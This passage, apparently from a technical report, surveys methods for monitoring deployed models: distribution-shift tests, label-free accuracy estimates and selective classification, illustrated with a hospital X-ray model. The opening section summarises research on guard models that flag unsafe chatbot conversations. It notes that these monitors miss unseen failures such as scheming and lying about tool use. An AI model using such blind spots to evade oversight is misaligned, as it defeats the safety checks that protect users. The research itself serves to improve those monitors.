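Companies that offer chatbots often use a second model, called a guard model, to flag unsafe conversations. It learns from labelled examples, so it may miss kinds of failure that its developers didn't foresee. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark called MOOD to test whether OOD detectors can help.

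Commercial guard models have learned from so many examples that it is hard to find a kind of failure missing from their training data. The researchers therefore trained their own on about 85,000 conversations, leaving out seven kinds of failure, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), extreme flattery, scheming, insecure code and lying about the use of software tools. They set every threshold so that the system flagged 1% of safe, familiar conversations, then measured recall, the share of unsafe conversations it flagged.

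They added two OOD scores to the guard model's own. One was Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's internal features. The other was perplexity, a likelihood score for text that is high when a language model finds the words hard to predict. The weight given to these scores was the largest that didn't reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the unseen failures played no part in the tuning. These are the results for a guard model with 9 billion parameters:

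| System | Average recall, seven unseen failures | Jailbreaks | Scheming | Hidden tool use | Insecure code | False alarms on harmless Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| With perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 45.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10.9% |
| With Mahalanobis distance | 44.8% | 64.7% | 47.7% | 8.5% | 1.8% | 98.4% |
| With both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 51.4% | 2.2% | 0.6% | 97.8% |

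Adding both detectors raised average recall from 39% to 46%. In another family of models, a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and an OOD detector did at least as well as a model about 20 times larger without a detector. An ensemble of five guard models had an average recall of only 37.1%, because its members nearly always agreed.

Most of the gain came from failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. On insecure code and both kinds of deception about tools, no system reached 20%. Perplexity is an average over the whole conversation, so a few suspicious words in a long text hardly change it. Mahalanobis distance has the weakness that Li and colleagues describe. Feng and colleagues found that the features of several unseen failures were close to those of familiar conversations, and suggest the network had discarded distinctions that didn't matter in training.

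The last column shows the main drawback. The researchers translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, which was absent from the guard model's training set. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but the system flagged nearly all of them when it also used Mahalanobis distance. The 1% false-alarm rate therefore holds only for familiar conversations. If 1% of a service's safe conversations were in such a language, its overall false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to about 2%. Perplexity alone provided more than half of the improvement in recall with far fewer of these false alarms, so it may be the better choice for a service with varied users.

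Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance cut the false-alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. False alarms like these therefore take little data to fix once somebody has noticed them and checked that the conversations are harmless. A service would have to repeat this for every new language or format its users adopt, and until then it would keep flagging those users' ordinary conversations.

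## Noticing when the incoming data has changed

The hospital's model normally abstains on 20% of adult scans. In a batch of 400 scans, a little more than a day's work, that means about 80 abstentions. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8. A count of 112 would be four standard deviations above the expected 80. If the data had not changed, only about one batch in 13,000 would have that many or more.

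None of the 112 scans is suspicious on its own, because the model abstains on 2,000 scans in an ordinary month, but their total is. Averaging over a large batch mostly cancels chance differences between scans and preserves a change that affects every scan. Suppose a new X-ray machine makes each image brighter by 0.2 standard deviations of the usual brightness across images. Brightness would distinguish single new images from old ones with an AUROC of only 0.56. But the average brightness of 400 images has a standard error of 0.05 standard deviations, so the change moves the average by four standard errors.

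A batch is much less informative about a change that affects only a few inputs. If 8 scans in a batch of 400 came from children and the model abstained on all of them, the expected number of abstentions would rise only from 80 to about 86. Finding those scans still requires checking inputs individually.

The 112 abstentions don't show whether accuracy fell. A bus accident might have brought in many patients who are hard to X-ray without making the model less reliable on the predictions it did make. A faulty X-ray machine might have made those predictions worse too. Accuracy can also fall without any rise in abstentions.

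### Comparing old data with new

A two-sample test estimates how easily chance could explain the difference between two sets of data. Engineers can run this test on a model's input images, on compressed versions of them, or on the model's outputs.

**The chi-squared test** compares counts in two samples by adding up (O − E)²/E over all categories in both, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if the samples had the same proportions. Comparing 112 abstentions in 400 scans with last month's 2,000 in 10,000 gives 15.2. A value at least that large would occur by chance in about one in 10,000 comparisons.

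**The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test** compares a continuous quantity, such as confidence. If F(z) is the share of values at or below z, the test uses the largest gap between the two samples:

Z = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

If the largest gap is the 8 points at the abstention threshold, the p-value is about 1.5%. That is much weaker evidence than the chi-squared test gives, because this test allows for a gap at any confidence level. An engineer who runs this test on K features can apply the Bonferroni correction, which counts a result as significant only if its p-value is below α/K, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate.

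**A kernel test** compares many features at once. It uses a similarity κ(a, b), which is 1 for identical inputs and close to 0 for very different ones:

MMD² = mean κ(old, old′) + mean κ(new, new′) − 2 · mean κ(old, new)

The test statistic is close to zero if both samples come from the same distribution. To find the p-value, a program pools the old and new inputs, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups, and counts how often those groups differ at least as much as the real ones. The amount of computation grows with the square of the sample size.

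**A classifier test** trains a second model to tell old inputs from new ones, then tests it on inputs it has not seen. If nothing has changed, the second model should be right half the time. With 200 test scans, an accuracy of about 56% would be significant at the 5% level. The model can also pick out the scans most typical of the new data for a person to inspect.

**Black-box shift detection** applies such tests to the deployed model's own predictions. It is easiest to justify under label shift. Let π be the share of patients with a collapsed lung, s the share of collapses that the model detects, and f its false-alarm rate among other patients. Then

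share of positive predictions = s · π + f · (1 − π).

If s is 90% and f is 2%, a rise in π from 2.2% to 6.8% roughly doubles the share of positive predictions, from 3.9% to 8.0%. In 400 scans, that is about 32 positive predictions instead of 16. Any change in π would change this share as long as s and f differ. Developers can also solve the equation for π, but the answer is wrong if a new scanner has changed s or f.

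In an early comparison, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, simulated changes such as noise, rotation and missing classes in two sets of small images. They set each test to a 5% false-alarm rate. The table gives the share of shifts detected:

| What the test compared | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's class probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
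| Raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Compressed images, kernel test | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Old against new, classifier test | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

Using the model's class probabilities worked best overall, even for shifts other than label shift, and a deployed classifier computes them anyway. But when a shift affected only 10% of the images, this method detected it 54% of the time with 1,000 images. The networks are long outdated, and later experiments found shifts that this method almost always misses.

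### Choosing the batch size and the alarm level

A hospital that runs a test every day at the 5% level has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that each alarm requires a manual response, so users need to be able to set an acceptable rate of false ones. At the hospital, which processes 25 batches of 400 scans a month, the choice looks like this:

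| Abstentions that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Chance of catching a rise from 20% to 28% in one batch |
|---|---|---|
| 96 or more | 8 or 9 a year | 97% |
| 104 or more | One every year and a half | 83% |
| 112 or more | One every 43 years | 52% |

The middle threshold seems a reasonable compromise, because a rise that lasts several days has several chances to trigger it. But the figures are accurate only if scans vary independently. If injuries are more common on weekends or pneumonia is more common in winter, ordinary batches will vary more and cause more false alarms. The hospital should check the threshold against several months of its own past data.

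Larger batches can reveal smaller changes, but they take longer to fill. A rise of 8 percentage points in abstentions is four standard deviations in a batch of 400 scans. For a rise of 2 points to be four standard deviations, the batch must contain 6,400 scans, or about 19 days of work. A hospital can run a daily test for large changes and a monthly one for small changes, as long as it counts the false alarms from both.

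Monitoring can also work without a fixed batch size. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses confidence sequences, which are series of confidence intervals that all hold simultaneously. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance, so someone who recomputes it after each new case will eventually get an interval that misses the true value. With a 95% confidence sequence, the chance of this ever happening is at most 5%, however often people check.

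### Harmful and harmless shifts

With enough data, these tests can detect differences that have no effect on accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues divided photographs of objects by camera angle, using one half-circle of angles as old data and the other as new. The tests detected the change, but the classifier was just as accurate on the new angles. The tests also detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right, which did not reduce accuracy either.

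Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should go off only when the error rate has risen by more than a chosen tolerance, not whenever the data changes. A hospital would then not have to investigate every new camera angle, but it would need labels to measure the error rate.

Rabanser and colleagues tried to reduce the number of labels needed to estimate accuracy by having a classifier pick out the new images least like the old ones and labelling only those. They report that labelling between one in a thousand and one in a hundred of the images gave a good approximation. But the chosen images are not a random sample, so if a new machine produced a few badly blurred scans among many good ones, this method would probably overstate the fall in accuracy.

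### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's outputs alone. The simplest uses the average confidence as the estimate. For the hospital's uncalibrated model, this gives 94.2%, although only 90% of its predictions are right.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, correct for this with average thresholded confidence (ATC). On labelled validation data, they choose a threshold t so that

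share of cases with a score below t = error rate.

The estimated error rate on new data is the share of cases that score below t. The hospital's model has a 10% error rate, so 10% of its validation scans should score below t. If 14% of this month's scans score below t, the estimated accuracy is 86%.

Developers can also train two copies of a model on the same data from different random starting points, and use the share of new cases on which they disagree as an estimate of the error rate. This fails when the copies make the same mistakes. For example, two models that had both learned to look for chest drains would agree on many of the collapsed lungs they missed.

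Garg and colleagues compared these methods after temperature scaling. The table gives the average error of each accuracy estimate, in percentage points. The ATC score here is based on how concentrated the class probabilities are.

| New data | Average confidence | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the same classes (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images with natural shifts | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
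| Product reviews from other users | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row, but its estimates were off by 11 to 18 points when the new data contained unfamiliar subgroups, such as breeds missing from the training set. Children's scans would pose a similar problem for the hospital. ATC also relies on confidence falling when accuracy does. If a new scanner cut accuracy on the 8,000 confident scans from 96% to 90% without affecting confidence, overall accuracy would fall to 85.2%, but ATC would still estimate 90%.

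*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the first model's errors. It uses labelled data to choose a threshold for predicted error above which most cases have large actual errors. After deployment, it tracks the share of cases above the threshold, using a confidence sequence to control false alarms.

The second model, which predicts the first model's error, only has to rank cases roughly, not get the size of each error right. In tests on four tabular datasets, these error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in error, but the chosen thresholds still picked out 40% to 90% of the high-error cases. Usually no more than a quarter of the selected cases were false alarms.

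The guarantee against false alarms assumes that cases which merely look difficult don't become more common after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold exactly, though they found only small violations in realistic settings. At the hospital, it could fail if a machine produced grainy but readable images.

### Why some shifts leave no trace

None of these methods can detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged. Suppose 3% of the hospital's scans show a thin rim of air that the department used to ignore, and the model correctly reports no collapse on all of them. If the department starts counting the rim as a collapse, the model's predictions on these 300 scans a month become wrong and accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, but every label-free estimate stays the same.

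Even when the inputs change, the change may not show how much accuracy has fallen. A simpler model might report a collapse whenever it finds a certain shadow. If collapses occur in 10% of patients, and the shadow appears in 90% of those patients and 5% of the others, then the shadow is present in 13.5% of scans and the model's error rate is 5.5%.

The shadow now appears in 22% of scans. If this is label shift, twice as many patients have a collapse, and the error rate is 6.0%. If it is covariate shift, a scan with the shadow is as likely as before to show a collapse, and the error rate is 8.2%. The images are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which error rate applies. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that one can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy without new labels only if the assumptions about the shift fix the relation between inputs and right answers.

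Label shift usually changes the mix of inputs too, so a test can detect without labels that something has changed, though it needs further assumptions to tell which kind of shift is responsible. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) therefore overstate slightly in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* when they write that covariate shift is the only kind that can be identified without labels.

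### Looking for disagreement on new data

Ginsberg and colleagues developed Detectron, a test that measures how easily new classifiers can disagree with the deployed model on new data. It trains the classifiers to match the right answers on the training data but contradict the deployed model on a small batch of new cases. These two goals conflict if the new cases resemble the training data. Otherwise, the training data places few limits on predictions for the new cases, so the classifiers can easily contradict the deployed model.

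With two classes, a classifier learns to contradict the deployed model by training on the opposite of that model's predictions. Detectron gives the examples in the new batch so little weight that disagreeing on all of them counts for less than one training example. It repeats the procedure on batches of familiar data, 100 times by default, and raises an alarm if disagreement on the new batch is higher than on 95% of the familiar ones. A second version uses entropy, which measures how spread out the classifiers' averaged probabilities are.

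Detectron has to train new models during monitoring, with access to the original training data. D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, introduced, avoids both requirements. It has three steps:

1. **Train.** The developer builds the model with a last layer that produces a probability distribution over the raw scores instead of a single set of scores. The average prediction serves as the model's output.
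2. **Calibrate.** On a batch of m familiar cases, D3M draws thousands of alternative sets of predictions from this distribution and records the highest disagreement with the model's output. It repeats this for many batches to learn what is normal.
3. **Deploy.** D3M does the same for each new batch and raises an alarm if the highest disagreement exceeds a chosen percentile of the familiar results.

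For alternative set k, the disagreement is the share of the m cases on which its prediction ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ differs from the model's output ȳᵢ:

φ = maxₖ (1/m) Σᵢ 1[ŷᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ ≠ ȳᵢ]

Both papers tested their methods on three shifts known to lower accuracy. Camelyon17 contains cancer-detection slides from different hospitals, CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs meant to resemble an older collection, and the heart-disease data contains patient records from different countries. The table shows the share of shifted batches that each method flagged.

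| Data | Batch size | Black-box shift detection | Detectron (disagreement) | Detectron (entropy) | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 16% | 97% | 97% | 89% |
| | 20 | 38% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| | 50 | 87% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 7% | 37% | 35% | 40% |
| | 20 | 5% | 54% | 56% | 45% |
| | 50 | 12% | 83% | 92% | 74% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 13% | 24% | 45% | 38% |
| | 20 | 22% | 57% | 88% | 25% |
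| | 50 | 46% | 82% | 100% | 69% |

D3M did much better than black-box shift detection on the cancer slides, especially with small batches. Detectron's entropy version, which Nguyen and colleagues left out of their comparison, beat D3M in eight of the nine rows. On heart disease, D3M detected 99% of the shifted batches with 200 cases, but its results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points.

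The comparison also favours D3M. Nguyen and colleagues allowed it a 10% false-alarm rate, but their figures for the other methods match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured at 5%. Nguyen and colleagues also tuned D3M's settings for the highest detection rate and counted only runs with false-alarm rates below 10%. A hospital can't tune a detector on a shift that hasn't happened, so it should expect worse results.

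D3M's main advantage over simpler shift tests is that it is meant to ignore harmless changes. Nguyen and colleagues tested this on records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, using a model that predicts death within 14 days. The model's performance barely changed over several years, and D3M raised few alarms. In another test, they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added patients over 85 to the new data. The model's performance clearly fell, and D3M detected the change about as well as the strongest alternatives.

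Even so, disagreement is only indirect evidence of error. The model may be right about a child's scan even if other models that fit the adult data equally well would disagree. The theory behind D3M assumes that the right answer for each input stays the same, so it doesn't cover the case of the thin rim of air. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that for some harmful shifts the detection rate stays close to the false-alarm rate, however large the batch is.

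### Replaying a change on labelled data

Engineers sometimes know more about a change than can be learned from the inputs alone. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use this knowledge to estimate a deployed model's current performance. They distinguish changes in the population from faults in the system that prepares the data. For example, a music service might record less listening because its customers are losing interest, or because a failed database operation has replaced their activity with zeros. The recorded numbers could look the same in both cases, but customers become more likely to leave only if they are losing interest.

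Their method reproduces both kinds of change on older data with known labels. For a population change, it gives more weight to the older cases that have become more common:

weight = P_new(A) / P_old(A),

where A stands for features that the fault has not affected. For a data fault, it damages the older records in the same way, for example by deleting the same share of ages. It then runs the model on the altered records and compares the predictions with the labels.

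In October 2026, this was one of the most recent approaches to the problem. The researchers tested it on 12 public tables of data and three prediction tasks that ran over time, with real population changes and simulated faults. When values were missing, the average error of the accuracy estimate was:

| Method | 12 public tables | Customers leaving a music service |
|---|---|---|
| Assume no change | 3.4 points | 13.5 points |
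| Reweight for observed changes in the data | 2.6 points | 4.9 points |
| Reproduce both the population change and the fault | 1.7 points | 3.0 points |

The combined method was usually the best, but on some measures of loan-default prediction, assuming no change gave a smaller error. In a 12-week example with the music service, the method also missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. The simulated faults did not cause the fall, and the researchers could not determine what did.

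The same example shows that the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a database fault affected many customers, but repairing it would have improved performance very little. In week 12, restoring out-of-date activity records would have lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of departing customers found with the share of alarms that are correct. These experiments used tabular data, and the main tests assumed that engineers had already identified every fault. Recreating the effect of a failing X-ray machine on old images could be much harder than recreating a fault in a table.

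### Checking accuracy with fresh labels

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the University of Michigan. The alert came from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software. The hospital turned it off in April 2020 because the COVID-19 pandemic had changed the patient mix and the model was raising spurious alerts. The pandemic had also changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which is an example of concept shift. A monitor of the incoming data could have detected the change in patients, but doctors had to determine that the extra alerts were wrong.

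*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at the same hospital system in 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic. The model's AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 the developer had reported. It raised alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. A shift detector that used the hospital's 2019 data as its reference would have treated this poor performance as normal.

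Label-free alarms can't show whether accuracy has fallen, but a random sample of fresh labels can. At the hospital, radiologists already review the 2,000 doubtful scans each month, so the extra labels should come from the accepted ones. Suppose they read 300 of these, chosen at random after the alarm, without seeing the model's predictions. They should find about 12 errors if the error rate is still the usual 4%, and about 30 if the new scanner has raised it to 10%.

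| Errors in 300 accepted scans | Measured error rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 7.1% to 13.9% |

These 300 readings add only 15% to the number of scans that radiologists review each month. They can reveal an increase in errors even if neither the images nor the model's confidence shows it. They can also reveal errors caused by concept shift, provided the radiologists apply the current definition of a collapsed lung.

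The sample of accepted scans has to be random. The 2,000 reviewed scans are the ones that were difficult for the model, so accuracy on them is a poor guide to accuracy on the accepted scans. Patients who later have a CT scan aren't representative either. The hospital can still use the reviewed scans to estimate overall accuracy, by weighting accuracy on them at 20% and accuracy on the accepted scans at 80%.

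The hospital would need about 2,600 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 5%, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A sample of 300 accepted scans would be too small for that. It would also include only about 15 patients with a collapsed lung and no drain, too few to measure a change in that group, so the hospital would have to sample more of those patients separately.

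Radiologists could also label about 10 accepted scans every day, without waiting for an alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their test for labels that arrive gradually or late. It raises an alarm when

lower bound on the current error rate > upper bound on the original error rate + tolerance.

In its most general form, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so it can react slowly after a long good period. Suppose the hospital has labelled 3,600 scans over a year with a 4% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 10%. If the test tolerates a rise of one percentage point, the average must exceed 5% before it raises an alarm. That would take 720 more labels, or more than two months, and allowing for chance would make the delay longer. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at each point in time, so that earlier good results don't mask a recent rise in errors.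 The hospital would then have to accept occasional false alarms, because each new test could raise one.

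## Combining the checks and handling what they flag

The hospital now has two scores for each scan: the model's confidence and a detector's measure of how far the scan is from the training data. A score that gets better at flagging unfamiliar scans can get worse at catching the model's ordinary mistakes, which is a reason to keep both scores even though using one would be simpler.

### Why one score does not serve both purposes

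Research on OOD detection usually divides inputs into familiar and unfamiliar ones. The hospital needs to divide them differently, so that it can use the model's correct predictions on adults and withhold its wrong predictions on adults and all its predictions on children.

Suppose a batch contains six adult scans that the model reads correctly, two adult scans that it misreads and two children's scans. Radiologists have time to review only the four scans with the lowest scores. Score A ranks a misread adult scan lowest, then a child's scan, the other misread adult scan and the other child's scan, so the radiologists review every scan that needs it. Score B ranks the two children's scans lowest, followed by two adult scans that the model read correctly. Score B's AUROC for telling children from adults is 1.0, compared with 0.81 for score A, but both misread scans go unreviewed.

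Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, found this pattern in a real network trained on 200 classes of photographs, with nature photographs as the unfamiliar inputs. The energy score was better than confidence at separating familiar from unfamiliar images, but only because it scored the network's mistakes more like its correct predictions, which made it worse at telling those two apart. It was no better than confidence at separating unfamiliar images from correct predictions. This makes sense because training pushes the class probabilities to reflect which answer is right, while many detection scores gain their advantage from other information.

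*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues that many detection studies state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but instead test whether a score can identify outliers. People can disagree about whether an ape of an unfamiliar breed is an outlier for a classifier of apes and bears, but they can check whether the classifier called it a bear. When the researchers compared scores from several fields on altered images, new subgroups and new classes, plain confidence did best overall. However, they ranked the scores by AURC, and three of the four authors later helped to show that AURC gives too much weight to a few confident errors. The exact ranking is therefore less certain than the paper's criticism of the tests.

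### The optimal rule

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the best possible rule when both kinds of mistake have a cost. Let r(x) be the chance that the prediction is wrong if input x is familiar, and let π be the share of unfamiliar inputs. The ratio g(x) = p_out(x)/p_in(x) measures how much more typical x is of unfamiliar inputs than of familiar ones. With costs measured in reviews, the system should withhold the prediction when

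(cost of an error) · r(x) + (cost of accepting an unfamiliar input) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > 1.

If unfamiliar inputs cost nothing, this is Chow's rule. If ordinary errors cost nothing, only g(x) matters.

At the hospital, π/(1 − π) is 200/10,000, or 0.02. If either kind of mistake costs as much as 20 reviews, the rule becomes 20 · r(x) + 0.4 · g(x) > 1. The confidence a scan needs then depends on how unusual it looks:

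| Calibrated confidence | Expected cost of an ordinary error, in reviews | Review the scan if g(x) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 97% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| 100% | 0 | 2.5 |

Confidence alone can't reproduce this table, because two scans with the same confidence can have very different values of g(x).

Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, solve a version with a target instead of a review cost. The system must accept at least a share t of familiar inputs, and it minimises

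(1 − α) · (selective risk on familiar inputs) + α · (share of unfamiliar inputs accepted).

The solution is to rank inputs by r(x) + [α · t/(1 − α)] · g(x) and accept those with the lowest values. The proof resembles the one for the knapsack problem. Each accepted input adds some risk and counts toward the required share t, so the system should start with the inputs that add the least risk per unit of share.

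The choice of α depends on the unknown share π, even though this version does not include π explicitly. At α = 0.5, one percentage point of selective risk counts as much as one percentage point of unfamiliar inputs accepted. With 8,000 accepted adult scans, that gives 80 errors the same weight as 2 accepted children's scans. To count an accepted child's scan the same as an adult error, the hospital would need an α of about 0.024, which it can calculate only from the number of children's scans it expects.

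### Why familiar data alone are not enough

Franc and colleagues also conclude that no algorithm can learn the optimal rule from familiar data alone without making assumptions about the unfamiliar inputs. Their proof, which builds on an impossibility result by Fang and colleagues, has a gap because it treats a threshold that varies with the data as a fixed cost. However, a small example leads to the same conclusion.

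Suppose half of all adult scans are dark and half are bright, and the model is equally accurate on both. The system has to accept at least half of the adult scans. At hospital A, every child's scan is dark, so the best rule accepts only bright scans and lets no children's scans through. At hospital B, every child's scan is bright, so the best rule accepts only dark scans, which also excludes every child's scan there.

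An algorithm trained only on adult scans gets the same data at both hospitals. If its rule accepts a fraction *a* of dark scans and a fraction *b* of bright ones, *a* and *b* must add up to at least 1. The rule therefore accepts at least half of the children's scans at one of the hospitals, however many adult scans the algorithm is trained on.

Developers can escape this result with an assumption, for example that unfamiliar inputs lie far from all familiar ones, or with data from deployment. Franc and colleagues propose the second option in a method called POSCOD. It trains a classifier to distinguish the training inputs from a batch of unlabelled inputs collected in use. From this it estimates d(x), which is how many times more common an input like x is in deployment than in training. Since d(x) = (1 − π) + π · g(x),

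g(x) = [d(x) − (1 − π)]/π.

On photographs in 1,000 classes, the area under the combined-risk curve, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, was 12.7% with confidence alone and 14.5% with the estimate of g(x) alone. Combining the two with POSCOD reduced it to 5.8%.

The test was easier than the hospital's problem. Half of its unlabelled images were unfamiliar, and they came from the same collections as the unfamiliar test images. At the hospital, only about 2% of scans would be unfamiliar. A type of scan that is 2% more common in deployment than in training would then have a g(x) of about 2, which is the borderline for reviewing a scan classified with 99% confidence. An ordinary seasonal change or a harmless new scanner could cause that increase.

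A deployment sample can help less when its unfamiliar inputs come from a different source than those the model meets later. Narasimhan and colleagues found that their version trained on mixed data did best on five of seven test sets when the unfamiliar images in training and testing came from the same source. When the sources differed, a simpler version that used only familiar data often did better.

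### Four practical combinations

**SIRC** multiplies the model's doubt by a factor that depends on a detection score. Xia and Bouganis define the combined score as

−(1 − confidence) · (1 + exp(−b · [S − a])),

where S is the detection score, a is three standard deviations below its mean on familiar data, and b is 1 divided by that standard deviation. For a scan with an average detection score, the factor is 1.05, so a doubt of 3% hardly changes. At three standard deviations below the mean, the doubt doubles to 6%. At five, it rises to 25%.

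This preserves the model's ability to rank ordinary mistakes, because the factor is close to 1 for most familiar inputs. SIRC's weakness is that it multiplies the two risks, while the optimal rule adds them. If the model is 99.9% confident in its prediction for a very unusual scan, even a factor of 8.4 raises the doubt only from 0.1% to 0.8%.

Xia and Bouganis report that SIRC consistently matched or beat plain confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues tested SIRC with a different network. One version beat confidence on seven of eight sets of unfamiliar images, but another did so on only four.

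Adding the risks isn't always better in practice. Narasimhan and colleagues put the same two detection scores into their additive rule. The rule beat both versions of SIRC on five of the eight sets with one score, but was worse than plain confidence on all eight with the other. The optimal rule requires g(x), and an ordinary detection score can be a poor substitute for it.

**Two thresholds** are easier to explain. The system accepts a prediction only if the scan looks familiar enough and the model is confident enough. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested this with many detection scores in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*. They counted every accepted unfamiliar image as an error and averaged the error rate over different levels of coverage. The table shows the results for confidence alone and for confidence combined with the best second score.

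| Network and familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Confidence alone | With a second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 100 classes | Near | 0.202 | 0.196 | 3% |
| | Far | 0.368 | 0.313 | 15% |
| DeiT-B, 1,000 classes | Near | 0.241 | 0.226 | 6% |
| | Far | 0.098 | 0.077 | 21% |
| DINOv3, 1,000 classes | Near | 0.168 | 0.146 | 13% |
| | Far | 0.048 | 0.039 | 18% |

The paper describes the gains on near-OOD images as marginal. That fits the two older networks better than DINOv3, a large network from 2025. But all these figures are optimistic, because they use the pair of thresholds that works best on the test images at each level of coverage. Adding a second score can't make such a result worse, since that score's threshold can always be set to accept everything.

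In a more realistic test, Li and colleagues chose the thresholds using one set of unfamiliar images and applied them to another. The F1 score, which here combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of familiar images accepted and classified correctly, was 24.4 with confidence alone and 26.0 with two thresholds. The best thresholds for the second set would have given 31.9. Adding a second score gained 1.6 points, less than the 5.9 points lost by choosing the thresholds on different images.

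Two separate thresholds also miss scans that are slightly suspicious on both scores. With the hospital's costs, an adult scan needs 95% confidence if nothing else is wrong, and a prediction with 100% confidence needs a g(x) below 2.5. A scan with 96% confidence and a g(x) of 1 passes both tests, but its combined expected cost is 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 reviews, so it should go to a radiologist.

*Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) adds an "unfamiliar" class to the model's existing classes. The method relabels the 5% of familiar validation images with the most unusual detection scores as members of this class, then fits a curve that converts the detection score into a raw score for the class. Suppose the model's raw scores for a child's scan are 3.6 and −1.0, which would normally give 99% confidence in the first class. If the unfamiliar class gets a raw score of 5.0,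 the probabilities become 20%, 0.2% and 80%, and the system withholds the prediction.

With a nearest-neighbour score, the system missed fewer unfamiliar images than a detector with a fixed threshold and no access to the model's confidence. The share it failed to reject was 5.1 percentage points lower than the detector's 73.3% on one near-OOD set, and 7.4 points lower than its 58.5% on one far-OOD set. Error on ordinary images barely changed, but ECE rose by 2.9 points on artistic versions of familiar objects. The extra class was trained on unusual examples of familiar images, so a probability of 80% for this class doesn't mean an 80% chance that the scan came from elsewhere.

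*Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) describes a method that withholds a prediction when the model's confidence is likely to be inaccurate, even if that confidence is high. For example, among patients with a predicted disease risk of 30% whose predictions are not withheld, about 30% should develop the disease. A small second network uses the model's confidence and several outlier scores to determine which predictions to withhold. The researchers train it on data they have altered so that the model is miscalibrated on some of it.

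One test of the new method used a model that predicts from a CT scan whether a patient will develop lung cancer within six years. Rejecting the model's least confident predictions would disproportionately exclude patients who later developed cancer, because the model was most confident about people at very low risk. The new method excluded fewer of these patients and gave better-calibrated risks, but the test covered only 1,337 scans and the results varied considerably.

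This method suits a tool that gives doctors a risk estimate better than it suits the hospital's model. After temperature scaling, the model's confidence on the doubtful scans is 68% and its accuracy is 66%, so the method would accept most of them, and about a third of the predictions would be wrong. The method could help with patients who have no chest drain, for whom the model's confidence is 96% and its accuracy is 60%, but only if the second network can recognise them.

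The hospital could reasonably start with two thresholds and switch to an additive rule once it has enough examples of unfamiliar scans to estimate g(x). Two thresholds also make it clear why each scan was withheld, which helps the radiologist who reviews it.

### How independent the measures are

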